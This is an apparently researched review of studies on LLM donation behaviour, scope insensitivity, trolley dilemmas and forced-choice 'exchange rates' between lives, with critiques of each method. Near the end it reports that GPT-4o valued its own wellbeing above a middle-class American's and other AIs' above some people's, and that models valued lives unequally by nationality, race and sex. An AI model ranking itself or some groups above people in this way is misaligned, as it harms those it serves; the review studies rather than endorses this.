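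A better test would change the state directly. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with dictator games. A model gave away 49.1% of its money when the prompt made it generous and 22.1% when the prompt made it selfish. The researchers used this contrast to find internal features linked to giving, then tested whether they influenced the model's choices. Doing the same with Rokia's letter and the statistics could show whether something like distress produces the difference in donations.

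### Reasoning before giving

Because deliberation lowered people's gifts to Rokia, Raiyan expected that asking models to reason would shrink the effect. He compared four versions of the prompt, one without a reasoning instruction and three with instructions to think step by step about the situation in general, the victims' feelings, or cost-effectiveness.

| Reasoning instruction | Child | Statistics | d |
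|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The general step-by-step instruction increased giving to the child by 26 cents and left giving to statistical victims almost unchanged. The instruction to think about cost-effectiveness removed the gap, mainly because it increased giving to statistical victims by 40 cents. It raised both amounts, whereas Small and colleagues' lesson had made people consistent by reducing their gifts to Rokia.

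To explain the step-by-step result, Raiyan proposes that each sympathetic sentence about the child makes the next one more sympathetic, until the model gives more. He says that researchers still need to check this against the models' written reasoning. One reason to doubt it is that the answer format still puts the donation first. A model that followed the format exactly would write the amount before any visible reasoning, so sympathy could not build up in the text beforehand.

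Another possible explanation involves no emotion. The instruction asked models to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. Rokia's letter promises that the gift will change her life for the better, while the statistical letter promises no result. That promise could lead a model to favor Rokia even if it weighed only impact. This idea is also untested, but it would explain why an instruction that mentions effectiveness increased the effect.

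The average again combines models with very different results. Under the step-by-step instruction, d was −1.10 for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The $5 limit inflates Llama's figure, because Llama gave the maximum for the child almost every time.

There is only weak evidence that training a model to reason reverses the effect while asking it to reason strengthens it. Two of the models that gave more to statistical victims in the first experiment were DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, and GPT-5.2. But at temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 showed no gap and GPT-5.2 favoured the child. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also released as a reasoning model, has one of the largest effects in the table.

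Reasoning has reduced other biases in models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before unrelated moral choices. Unpleasant passages made models less likely to follow common moral rules. In clear-cut cases, the drop averaged more than 30% for one small Llama model. Letting models reason first weakened this effect but did not remove it. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models acting as schedulers chose which of two patients should get a medical appointment. Requiring them to explain their choices often reduced the bias.

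Shaw and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-4B's reasoning noted that the user had a messy roommate and might therefore be in a bad mood, then turned to what such a person would probably do. The model was using the irrelevant passage as evidence about human behaviour. Raiyan asked his models to answer "as a person would", so they may have used step-by-step reasoning to predict more carefully what a typical donor would do. Reading their reasoning could show whether they did.

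### Teaching models about the bias

In another experiment, half the prompts included a short lesson about the effect, modelled on the one in Small and colleagues' study. The lesson left donations to identified children unchanged but reduced donations to statistical victims by 18 cents, which widened the gap from 36 cents to 54. Raiyan says that this closely replicates the human result, but in people the lesson reduced gifts to Rokia, the identified child. Only GPT-OSS-20B responded the way people did.

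A model playing an ordinary participant might reasonably respond this way. The lesson describes how people behave and does not ask anyone to behave differently. Because it states that statistics seldom evoke strong reactions, a model trying to answer like a person has a reason to donate less after reading statistics.

The size of the change should also be treated with caution. Without the lesson, the gap was 36 cents, compared with 17 cents in the reasoning experiment's first condition, even though the models saw the same letters, persona and donation question. That difference is as large as the effect of the lesson. The teaching experiment also included a question that mentioned the identifiable-victim effect by name, which may have influenced donations if models saw it before answering.

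Raiyan uses that extra question to argue for a "bias blind spot", reporting that 94.5% of models could identify and define the effect but failed to correct for it. Since 94.5% of 16 models is not a whole number, the figure must be a share of answers. The question also named the effect and asked whether the model was aware of it, so a "yes" is weak evidence of understanding. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find passages in news stories likely to bias a reader, measures recognition more directly, though a model could recognise such an appeal and still give more in response to it.

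Telling models outright to be consistent did little better. One prompt called favouring identifiable victims irrational and told the model to give where the money would do the most good. The effect was 0.27 with this prompt, and 0.35 and 0.30 with two prompts that only described how people react, but the differences were not significant. Shaw and colleagues similarly found that telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the influence of emotional passages, and in two model families it made that influence stronger.

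The cost-effectiveness instruction worked better than the request for consistency, perhaps because it specified what to calculate, namely lives saved per dollar and the value of each further dollar. Models asked to be consistent had to decide for themselves what consistent giving required.

### Arithmetic and side-by-side choices

Raiyan also had models complete a short task before reading the letter. Some solved five arithmetic problems, and others gave one-word emotional reactions to things such as a newborn kitten. Models gave the child $3.35 after the emotional task and $2.84 after the arithmetic (d = 0.51). The task made little difference to what they gave statistical victims (d = 0.09).

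In his summary of ways to reduce the bias, Raiyan states that arithmetic lowered the identifiable-victim effect from 0.51 to 0.08, a reduction of 84%. But 0.51 is the difference in donations to the child between the two tasks, and this experiment did not measure the effect in models that had done no task. The reported averages imply that the child's advantage was about 50 cents after the emotional task and 8 cents after arithmetic. In two other experiments with the same persona and no prior task, it was 16 and 17 cents. Compared with those experiments, arithmetic may have halved the effect, while the emotional task roughly tripled it.

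The gap widened with the lesson, but the same summary gives the lesson's effect as a change from 0.35 to 0.19, which looks like an improvement. The first number is the gap in dollars without the lesson, and the second is the effect size (d) for the fall in donations to statistical victims.

Raiyan counts showing models both letters among the methods that worked, concluding that it halved the identifiable-victim effect. Models that saw only one letter gave an average of $2.94 to the child and $2.78 to statistical victims (d = 0.14). When models saw both letters, the reported average was $2.85. However, the halved effect (d = 0.07) compares this condition with the child's letter alone, so it does not measure how strongly models preferred the child once they could compare the two causes.

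The models' division of the $5 does measure this. When they saw both causes, they gave Rokia an average of $2.47 and the general fund $1.28, and kept $1.31. The $1.19 gap between the causes was about seven times the gap when models saw each letter separately. Some increase is natural, because a dollar given to one cause can't go to the other, so even a mild preference can decide where it goes. But people in Kogut and Ritov's study gave similar amounts when they saw both cases, unlike the models. The three averages add up to $5.06, and rounding can't explain the extra six cents, so some answers probably broke the rule that the amounts had to total $5.

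Seeing several appeals together can change models' other biases too. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that suggested different races and genders. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they saw several together. When the requests were identical apart from the names, models mostly divided the money equally. When the requests also had different stories, which made the test harder to recognise, the gap between races in how a $10,000 budget was divided grew from $36 to $121. Raiyan's models still favoured a named child over a fund for millions of people, even though they saw the two side by side and the contrast he was testing was easy to see.

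### The comparison with people

Raiyan calls the pooled effect of 0.223 about twice the human effect of 0.10 in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, but elsewhere in the preprint he calls the two comparable. When all the answers are included, the models' d is about 0.13, which is close to the human figure. Neither comparison is very informative, because the human figure averages many experiments with different appeals, while Raiyan says he put many identifying details in his letters and that this may explain the larger effect. Maier and colleagues tested people with materials much closer to his and found no effect.

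Models also tend to show larger effects than people in other psychology experiments. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, and their effects were consistently larger than the human ones. A high d for Rokia's letter therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are especially sensitive to identified victims.

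Raiyan changed the child's name and country in four of the five versions of Rokia's letter but kept the original study's design, so models may still have recognised it from their training text. Liu (2026), in the single-author preprint *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, took more care to prevent recall by changing names, settings and numbers. The preprint studies a related bias, the virtuous-victim effect, which is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. In one of Liu's stories, a student named Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and in a second version the classmate breaks it.

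Five models rated Lucia's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher. Liu used only ten valid answers per version, and in a more serious story the models' ratings were often already at the top of the scale. The result suggests that models can favour victims in text they have not seen before. It does not directly test the effect of identifying a victim, because Lucia is named in both versions.

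### Whether favouring a described victim is an error

Rokia's letter gives several good reasons to donate more to her, so doing so is not a mistake. It says that the money will go to her and improve her life, and it lists what she will get, including food, education and basic medical care. The statistical letter mentions far more people in need but does not say what a donation would achieve for any of them. A donor who took both letters literally could give more to Rokia because the benefit seems more certain.

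A good reply to this argument is that an informed donor would expect $5 to buy about the same amount of help in either condition, and would treat the promise about Rokia as a fundraising device. The prompt says in both conditions that donations to Save the Children will relieve a severe food crisis, and the statistical letter says that more than 11 million Ethiopians need food immediately. For that donor, giving different amounts would be inconsistent. The models' answers do not show which of these assumptions they made.

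The effect was much larger when the descriptions differed more in urgency. In the medical-centre experiment, the identified and unidentified child both had a life-threatening but treatable illness, and identification added 26 cents. In the experiment on cultural distance, the gap was about $1.08 (d ≈ 1.1). There, the identified child was dangerously underweight and might die without treatment, while the statistical text gave rates of poverty and illness. The prompt also asked for money towards "the medical treatment described below", though the statistical text described no treatment. Models may have been responding to this mismatch rather than to the child's identity.

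Lukk's benchmark supports the idea that what a description says matters more than whether it names someone. Every request in it came from a named person, but some people needed rent money because they had been laid off, and others because they had lost their jobs through drinking. The stated cause changed the models' decisions roughly ten times as much as the race or gender suggested by the name. Lukk found that models followed common human judgements about who deserves help. Those judgements are open to dispute, so a model may be using the information in a description badly.

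*BAIT*'s guidelines count a personal story as a trigger for the bias only if it replaces the wider evidence, not if statistics appear alongside it. Rokia's letter meets that standard, but a model given only that letter has no other appeal to compare it with. Raiyan's side-by-side choice is more informative because it presents both causes to the model, although only Rokia's option offers a definite recipient.

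Small and Loewenstein's field experiment offers a cleaner design because it varied only whether the charity had already chosen the family. Need, cost and benefit were the same in both versions, so if a model gave more when the family had already been chosen, the difference would be much harder to justify. None of Raiyan's ten experiments makes this comparison.

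## Insensitivity to numbers

A language model can handle numbers well in one kind of task and barely respond to them in another. Researchers have measured how much models give as the number of victims grows, how strongly they rate outcomes of different sizes, and whether they save the larger group when forced to choose. A model that always saves five people instead of four might still give less to famine relief than to one hungry child, or rate a loss of £10 as barely worse than a loss of £1.

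### Donations as the number of victims grows

In the seventh of his ten experiments, Raiyan again had the models play participants in an economics study. He described hungry children in Mali and asked how much of their $5 they would give. The models considered one number of children at a time, which was 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million. He presented each number with and without a comparison that made it easier to picture, such as a large football stadium for 100,000 children.

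The average donation fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, a drop of 28%. The decline averages about 14 cents for every tenfold increase in the number of victims. The comparisons raised donations for the two largest numbers but did not remove the decline.

The gap in donations between the smallest and largest numbers of victims was large relative to the spread of answers (Cohen's d of about 1). Across all six numbers, however, the number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in donations. A steady fall of 14 cents with each tenfold increase would have explained about 10%, so donations probably did not fall steadily.

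The number of victims explained 33% of the variation for Llama 3 70B and none of it for Granite or Qwen3-235B. Raiyan calls this lack of effect "total scale neglect", but Granite had given the full $5 almost every time in the first experiment. If it did the same here, the $5 limit would have hidden any response to the number of victims.

Part of the fall may be an identifiable-victim effect. The plain text for one child describes "a child named Amara, aged 6", whereas the example for 100,000 mentions only children in general. If the text for ten children also mentioned only children in general, going from one child to ten removed a name and an age as well as adding nine victims. In another experiment, Raiyan compared one unidentified child with eight, and the gap was only 20 cents.

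Raiyan also tested the shape of the decline. A line based on the logarithm of the number of victims explained 6% of the variation, and a line based on the number itself explained 2%. He takes this to confirm psychophysical numbing, but the comparison is weak because the six numbers are unevenly spaced. On a linear scale that includes 3 million, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are practically the same point. The logarithmic line would therefore fit better even if the entire decline occurred between Amara and the group of ten.

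The experiment produced 2,492 answers, or about 13 from each model for each number and version. Raiyan ran a single prompt that many times, so each number probably appeared in only two wordings, one for each version, and a quirk in either could have shifted that number's average. He also reports that the curve was stable across temperatures because the overall average donation hardly changed ($2.84 at temperature 0 and $2.87 at 0.7), but two curves can have the same average even if they slope in opposite directions.

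### What a flat or falling line shows

In the situation Raiyan described, it is reasonable to give the same amount however many victims there are, so equal giving alone doesn't show an error. Raiyan claims that a rational agent should give more as the number of victims rises. But if $5 feeds one child for a week, it does so whether one child is hungry or 3 million are, and a donor who cares only about what the gift achieves has the same reason to give in every case.

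A model that ignored the number would also produce a flat line, so the experiment can't distinguish careful reasoning from insensitivity. The question about drowning birds was different because people were paying to save all the birds, so a larger number meant a larger benefit. Raiyan's numbers describe how many children need help, not how many the donation would help. A better test of scope insensitivity would state that $5 treats one child in one version and 100 children in another. A model that gave the same amount in both would be ignoring a difference in how many children its money would treat.

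The number of people in need matters more when the budget is large. A $5 donation can usually be put to good use even if only ten children need food, but a government can't usefully spend all of a $50 million budget on feeding them, so it has good reason to set aside more for a larger famine.

A falling line is harder to defend, because it means the model gives less when more people need help, even though the same $5 would help just as many of them. It also goes beyond psychophysical numbing, in which each additional life still adds something to the total. The nearest human finding is what Västfjäll and colleagues called "compassion fade". According to Raiyan, they found that people's positive feelings declined as the number of endangered children rose from one to two to eight.

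A model could still have a reason to give less to the larger group. Its answer might rest on the assumption that a famine affecting 3 million children will attract help from governments and aid agencies, while Amara may have nobody else. The answer might also depend on how much of the need the money would meet, since $5 could make a visible difference to Amara but not to a national famine. Or the model might be predicting what an ordinary person would give, because it was prompted to answer as a person would.

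The locations in the prompt also don't match. The donation goes towards a food crisis "in Southern Africa and Ethiopia", but the children are in Mali, which is in West Africa. Taken literally, the prompt gives a model no reason to vary its donation with the number of hungry children in Mali.

Some of these explanations would be easy to test by stating in the prompt that each $5 feeds one child for a week, that no other aid is coming, and that the money will go to the children described. If donations still fell as the number in need rose, neither the hope of other help nor doubt about what the money buys would explain the drop.

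### How strongly models rate larger outcomes

Without its constant, the power function from the human studies of numbing is:

value = N^ρ

N is the size of the outcome, and ρ is the exponent (β in those studies). Doubling the outcome doubles its value if ρ is 1 and doesn't change its value if ρ is 0. The exponent matters most when sizes vary widely. For example, a thousandfold increase in size multiplies value by about 4 when ρ is 0.2, and by about 500 when ρ is 0.9.

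Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated this exponent for nine post-trained models. Each model rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Because the outcomes were money, the results don't directly measure how models value deaths.

When models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest amount was 60 times the smallest, so its rating would be about 4.5 times as strong with an exponent of 0.37, but only 4% stronger with an exponent of 0.01. GPT-4o mini was the least sensitive, with exponents no higher than 0.03. It rated almost any win about as strongly as the largest win, and did the same with losses.

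Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their own earlier ratings visible and, separately, all together in one list. They then did the same for percentage changes in a stock's price. The table shows the range of exponents across the two models for gains and losses.

| Outcomes | Rated alone | Earlier ratings visible | Rated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, £0.20 to £12 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
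| Changes in a stock price | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

When the models saw all the amounts together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. People also pay more attention to numbers when they can compare options, as most of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' students did when they saw three treatments side by side. The other seven models rated the amounts only one at a time, so it isn't clear whether their exponents would rise as much.

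The change between versions could reflect how models use the scale more than how they value money. A prompt that shows only a £2 win doesn't indicate whether the next amount will be £12 or £12,000, so the model has no basis for deciding how much of the scale to reserve. With the full list, it can give the largest amount the highest rating and space out the others.

Gemini 3 Flash's ratings show how the end of the scale can lower the exponent. It rated gains of £2 or less at 76% of the maximum on average, so its ratings for larger gains could be at most about 1.3 times as strong. Its ratings of losses had much more room to rise, averaging 19% of the maximum for small losses and 51% for losses of £6 or more. They grew less than threefold, while the amounts grew at least threefold and often far more, so the end of the scale doesn't explain all the compression. Eight of the nine models rated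 gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar task had rated the two about equally.

Marks and Vollberg compare the models' exponents with a standard human estimate of 0.88, which would make the response to the largest amount about 37 times as strong as the response to the smallest. But that estimate comes from people's choices between gambles, not from ratings of how they would feel, so the comparison can't separate differences between models and people from differences between choosing and rating.

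Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In a choice between £3 for certain and an even chance of £12 or nothing, the gamble is worth £6 on average. With an exponent of 0.2, however, the sure £3 has a value of about 1.25 and the gamble about 0.82, so a model that chose by such ratings would take the £3.

Most of the models did not choose this way. GPT-5 nano, Kimi K2.5 and three others took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the averages less closely. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled in either case.

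Marks and Vollberg then found that the ratings given by GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the amounts of money did. A model's ratings can therefore be almost flat while its choices track the amounts closely. The same could be true for numbers of lives, but that would have to be tested.

### Choosing the larger group

Trolley problems are the best-known test of whether a model saves more people when it can't save everyone. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 such dilemmas, some of them deliberately absurd. In the standard version, a trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever diverts it so that it kills one person instead. Another version is identical except that the diverted trolley kills four people.

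Every model pulled the lever in both dilemmas. Among the millions of people who had voted on the same dilemmas online, 73% pulled it to save five people at the cost of one, and 68% to save five at the cost of four. Reducing the net gain from four lives to one lowered the human share by only five percentage points. This small change doesn't necessarily show that people are insensitive to the numbers, because someone who always minimises deaths would pull the lever both times, and someone who refuses to kill would never pull it.

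For the same reason, the models' answers show the direction of their preference but not its strength. Under the power function, five lives are worth more than four whenever the exponent ρ is above 0, so a model with an exponent of 0.01 would pull the lever just as a model with an exponent of 1 would. The prompt also described each model as an ethics expert and required an answer, so the model's choice may reflect its prediction of what an expert would say about a famous problem.

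Numbers had less influence when they competed with another consideration. Ding and colleagues asked models to choose between saving a cat and saving five lobsters under different ethical instructions. Models saved the lobsters in 41% of answers when the prompt didn't specify an ethical theory, 29% when it told them to follow utilitarianism, and 81% when it told them to follow fairness and equality. In another dilemma, models had to choose between saving a best friend and saving five strangers. They saved the friend in 81% of answers when the instruction emphasised family loyalty and 13% when it emphasised fairness. The group sizes stayed the same within each dilemma, so the instruction changed how much the numbers counted.

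The figures for human responses in this work need checking before anyone relies on them. One table gives 38% as the share of people willing to sacrifice themselves to save five others, while the text refers to a public consensus of 82% in favour of self-sacrifice.

Mentioning a greater harm can also change a model's answer, even when the number of people in the dilemma stays the same. Sauter and Schirmer found this effect in most of the 22 models they tested in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). They gave the models dilemmas in which the model could prevent harm by breaking a moral rule, then added phrases that spelled out the benefit, such as "to prevent greater loss of life". Most of the changes they measured, including those from emotional details and personal relationships, made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and spelling out the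 benefit had the largest average effect. When a test changes both the number of victims and the description of the harm, a shift in the answers may therefore come from the description.

### When the order of the options looks like a preference

Small details of presentation can make a model appear to prefer saving more lives. Takemoto adapted the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. He gave models tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, each with a "Case 1" and a "Case 2", and found that most models preferred to save the larger group. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results, then found a flaw in the design.

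Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas that compared a larger group with a smaller one. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor saving more lives by 50 percentage points (75% minus 25%), even if it ignored the people involved.

When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences reversed on nearly all the attributes in the experiment, although the dilemmas were the same.

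Oh and Demberg then generated new dilemmas in which each kind of group was equally likely to come first or second. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of them and showed almost no preference on many attributes. The larger models they tested, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4, depended less on the labels and had more consistent preferences on several attributes. But many of these preferences differed from those Takemoto had reported.

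They also measured how often individual answers changed when they altered the prompt but kept its meaning. The table shows the percentage of answers that differed from those to the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Dilemma options swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
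| Two bars between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

A model that chose randomly between two options would change its answer about 50% of the time when asked again. Mistral changed its answer more often than that when the options swapped places, which would happen if it usually chose the same label or position regardless of the option's content. Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable of the four models, but more than a third of its answers changed when the labels swapped places.

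These percentages cover every kind of dilemma in the experiment, including choices between people and pets or between young and old, so they don't measure the stability of decisions about numbers alone. A model could also change a fifth of its answers and still usually save the larger group. When dilemmas are balanced, changes unrelated to group size would mostly weaken an average preference without creating a false one, but they would still matter to anyone relying on a single answer. The models compared here all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more stable.

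### Number saved or share saved

Neither the trolley problems nor the Moral Machine dilemmas can test for proportion dominance. When two groups are at risk and only one can survive, the larger group is also the larger share of those at risk, so picking it doesn't show whether a model is responding to the number of people saved or to the share. In the standard trolley problem, for example, pulling the lever saves five of the six people in danger, and in the harder version it saves five of nine.

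To separate the effect of the share saved from that of the number saved, a test has to vary the size of the group at risk independently of the number saved. For example, one programme could save all 100 people in a village, and another could save 150 of the 1,000 people in a town. A model would choose the village if it followed the share and the town if it followed the number. A stronger test would also describe each programme in a separate prompt, because models may pay more attention to the number when they can compare the options, as people do.

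Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' refugee-camp scenarios would also make a good test for models. A model might prefer to help the smaller camp because it follows a strict share rule or because it is numb to large numbers of deaths. Their comparison of equal gains in the share of water needs met could help to distinguish these explanations.

The same distinction applies to the falling donations in Raiyan's study. The prompts never stated how many children $5 would help, so a model had to guess both the number and the share. If it assumed that $5 would feed one child, the number helped was always one, while the share fell from all the children at risk to one in 3 million. A model that donated according to the share helped would then give less for larger groups, even if it understood exactly how many children were hungry.

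## Trading numbers of lives against nationality and cultural distance

An exchange rate between lives is the number of people from one country that a model treats as worth one person from another. It depends on how much the model favors some nationalities over others and how strongly it responds to the number of lives at stake. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated such rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that it valued American lives far below Pakistani ones. Critics have questioned whether the method creates the preferences it is meant to measure.

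### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The model sees two outcomes, labelled A and B, and has to answer with one letter. The prompt calls the outcomes "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. In the experiment on nationality, each outcome is that a certain number of people from one country survive a terminal illness. The researchers concentrated on pairs of outcomes that seemed close in value instead of testing every pair, because close comparisons are the most informative about the ranking. They asked about each chosen pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

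They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model prefers it. Because answers vary between runs, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, and the model for the choices is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other. The researchers chose the values of μ and σ that best matched the model's answers.

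For each country, they next fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved, b is the utility of saving one person, and a sets how quickly utility rises with the number. Each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69a, whether it is from 1 person to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The exchange rate comes from finding the number of Americans whose utility equals that of one Japanese person:

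N = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US)

Suppose that saving one Japanese person has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one American, that the slope a is 0.5 and that every σ is 1. (These numbers are invented.) When one person from each country is at stake, the model picks the Japanese person 79% of the time. The exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten Americans to one Japanese person. The table shows how the rate changes with the slope and the utility gap.

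| Slope a | Gap of 0.575 (66% of choices) | Gap of 1.15 (79% of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 10 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

Doubling the gap squares the exchange rate, and so does halving the slope. A model that responds weakly to numbers will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if nationality has only a modest influence on its choices. A rate of ten to one doesn't show by itself whether the model is strongly partial, insensitive to numbers or some of both.

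A single rate can also be misleading when two countries have different slopes, because the rate then changes with the number of lives at stake. If a is 0.5 for Japan and 0.4 for the United States, the same gap of 1.15 makes one Japanese life equivalent to about 18 American lives. With a hundred Japanese lives at stake, each is equivalent to 56 American lives.

### GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities

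GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. It also valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium reads the study's chart as ranking the countries, from most to least valued, as Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, with one Nigerian life worth about 20 American ones.

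This is partiality, because the outcomes differ only in nationality and number, but it isn't favouritism towards a home country in any obvious sense. The United States came last and Britain second to last, even though OpenAI is American and its models learn largely from English text. If GPT-4o had simply absorbed the national loyalties of its makers or of the people who wrote most of its training text, the order should have been close to the reverse.

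The order runs almost exactly from the poorest of these countries to the richest by income per person. GPT-4o may therefore have treated nationality as a sign of need and given priority to people from poorer countries. That would still be a questionable way to value lives when everyone compared has a terminal illness, but it would be a different bias from group loyalty.

Need doesn't explain all the study's exchange rates. When the comparison was between religions instead of countries, GPT-4o valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives, although atheists are not generally poorer than Christians. In another comparison, using years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. This seems to conflict with the allocation experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which agents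 showed no bias against humans. But those agents were playing schoolchildren dividing points, and all of GPT-4o's exchange rates depend on the same forced choices and curve-fitting.

### Whether forced choices create the preference

Exchange rates inferred from forced choices may not reflect a model's preferences, just as someone who always takes the left of two identical cereal boxes doesn't necessarily like it better. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a similar objection. The paper tests whether surveys can establish a model's cultural values, and in particular whether the results stay the same when the survey design changes. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it consistently valued human lives equally regardless of nationality. They conclude that a model's answers depend largely on how the questions are asked and don't reveal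 stable preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a model can express indifference in a forced choice by answering with the same letter when the options are swapped. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns consistent "A" answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between an American and a Pakistani, it could have shown this by giving the same letter in both orders.

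But a model could value lives equally and still break ties consistently. Suppose it always saves the larger group, and picks the poorer country only when the groups are the same size. It would always choose one Nigerian over one American, but two Americans over one Nigerian, so its exchange rate should lie between one and two Americans per Nigerian. If the experiment included only groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, the fitted curves could put the rate anywhere from one to ten, because no comparison would show where in that range the model switches. The best evidence of real partiality would be choices in which the model saves fewer people, such as one Pakistani over three Americans.

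A model may choose the neutral option, "All lives are equal", whenever it is available because that is the answer companies would want a chatbot to give. It may still favour some nationalities in a task that doesn't offer that option. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o may deny any preference if asked outright. Testing a model with or without the neutral option doesn't establish what it would do in practice. For example, a hospital system that ranks patients has no neutral option, but it has far more information about them than their nationality.

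In the version of *Utility Engineering* that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices in comparisons not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% of the choices of a program that answered at random. These tests used 500 outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Preferences between such outcomes are easy to predict, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly GPT-4o ranks a German life against a British one.

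### Changes of wording, language and reasoning

The word "observations" in the prompt matters because the value of a piece of news depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that their prompts don't specify a starting point. They point out that if a model already believed there was a cure for cancer, it might attach little value to learning of one.

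Nationality could affect this starting point. A model might assume that a sick American would probably have been treated anyway and that a sick Nigerian would not. The Nigerian's survival would then be a bigger improvement on what the model expected, even if it valued both lives equally. Adding that the patients "would otherwise die" would rule this out. One critic who reran the published code concluded that the chart of nationalities came from a version without those words.

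The same critic reran the full experiment with a reworded question. Preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker in both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The original wording had also led GPT-4o mini to put surprisingly low dollar values on human lives. With the new wording, it chose saving lives over receiving $30 in more than 99.9% of cases, whichever option came first. This suggests that some answers to the original question had little to do with how the model values people.

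Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether wording affected their results by varying the punctuation, option labels and phrasing of the question. In a separate test, they put the question after long passages of computer code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Results from Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish translations also correlated strongly with the English results in both models.

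GPT-4o's preferences correlated strongly across the seven languages, which is some evidence that it doesn't side with whichever community's language it is using. But this is a weak test, because the correlations cover outcomes of every kind. A model that prefers $500,000 to $10 in every language will produce a high correlation even if it ranks China a few places higher when asked in Chinese. Comparing the exchange rates across languages would be a better test. The strong correlations are also compatible with the critic's result for the same reason. Halving the gaps between countries would reduce an exchange rate of ten to about three, but would barely affect a correlation across hundreds of unrelated outcomes.

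The original prompt allows only a single-letter answer, so GPT-4o had to respond without reasoning first. In an online discussion of the results, the researchers said that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one. They suggested treating the two sets of answers as a model's quick values and its considered ones. If so, the ten-to-one rate describes snap judgements and may not apply to a system that reasons before it allocates anything.

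### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Arctotherium used a similar method on a range of newer ones and reported that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing lives equally across race and sex. The others valued white people or men much less than other groups. This suggests that unequal exchange rates are not unique to GPT-4o, but the finding concerns race and sex rather than nationality, and the objections to forced choices also apply to it.

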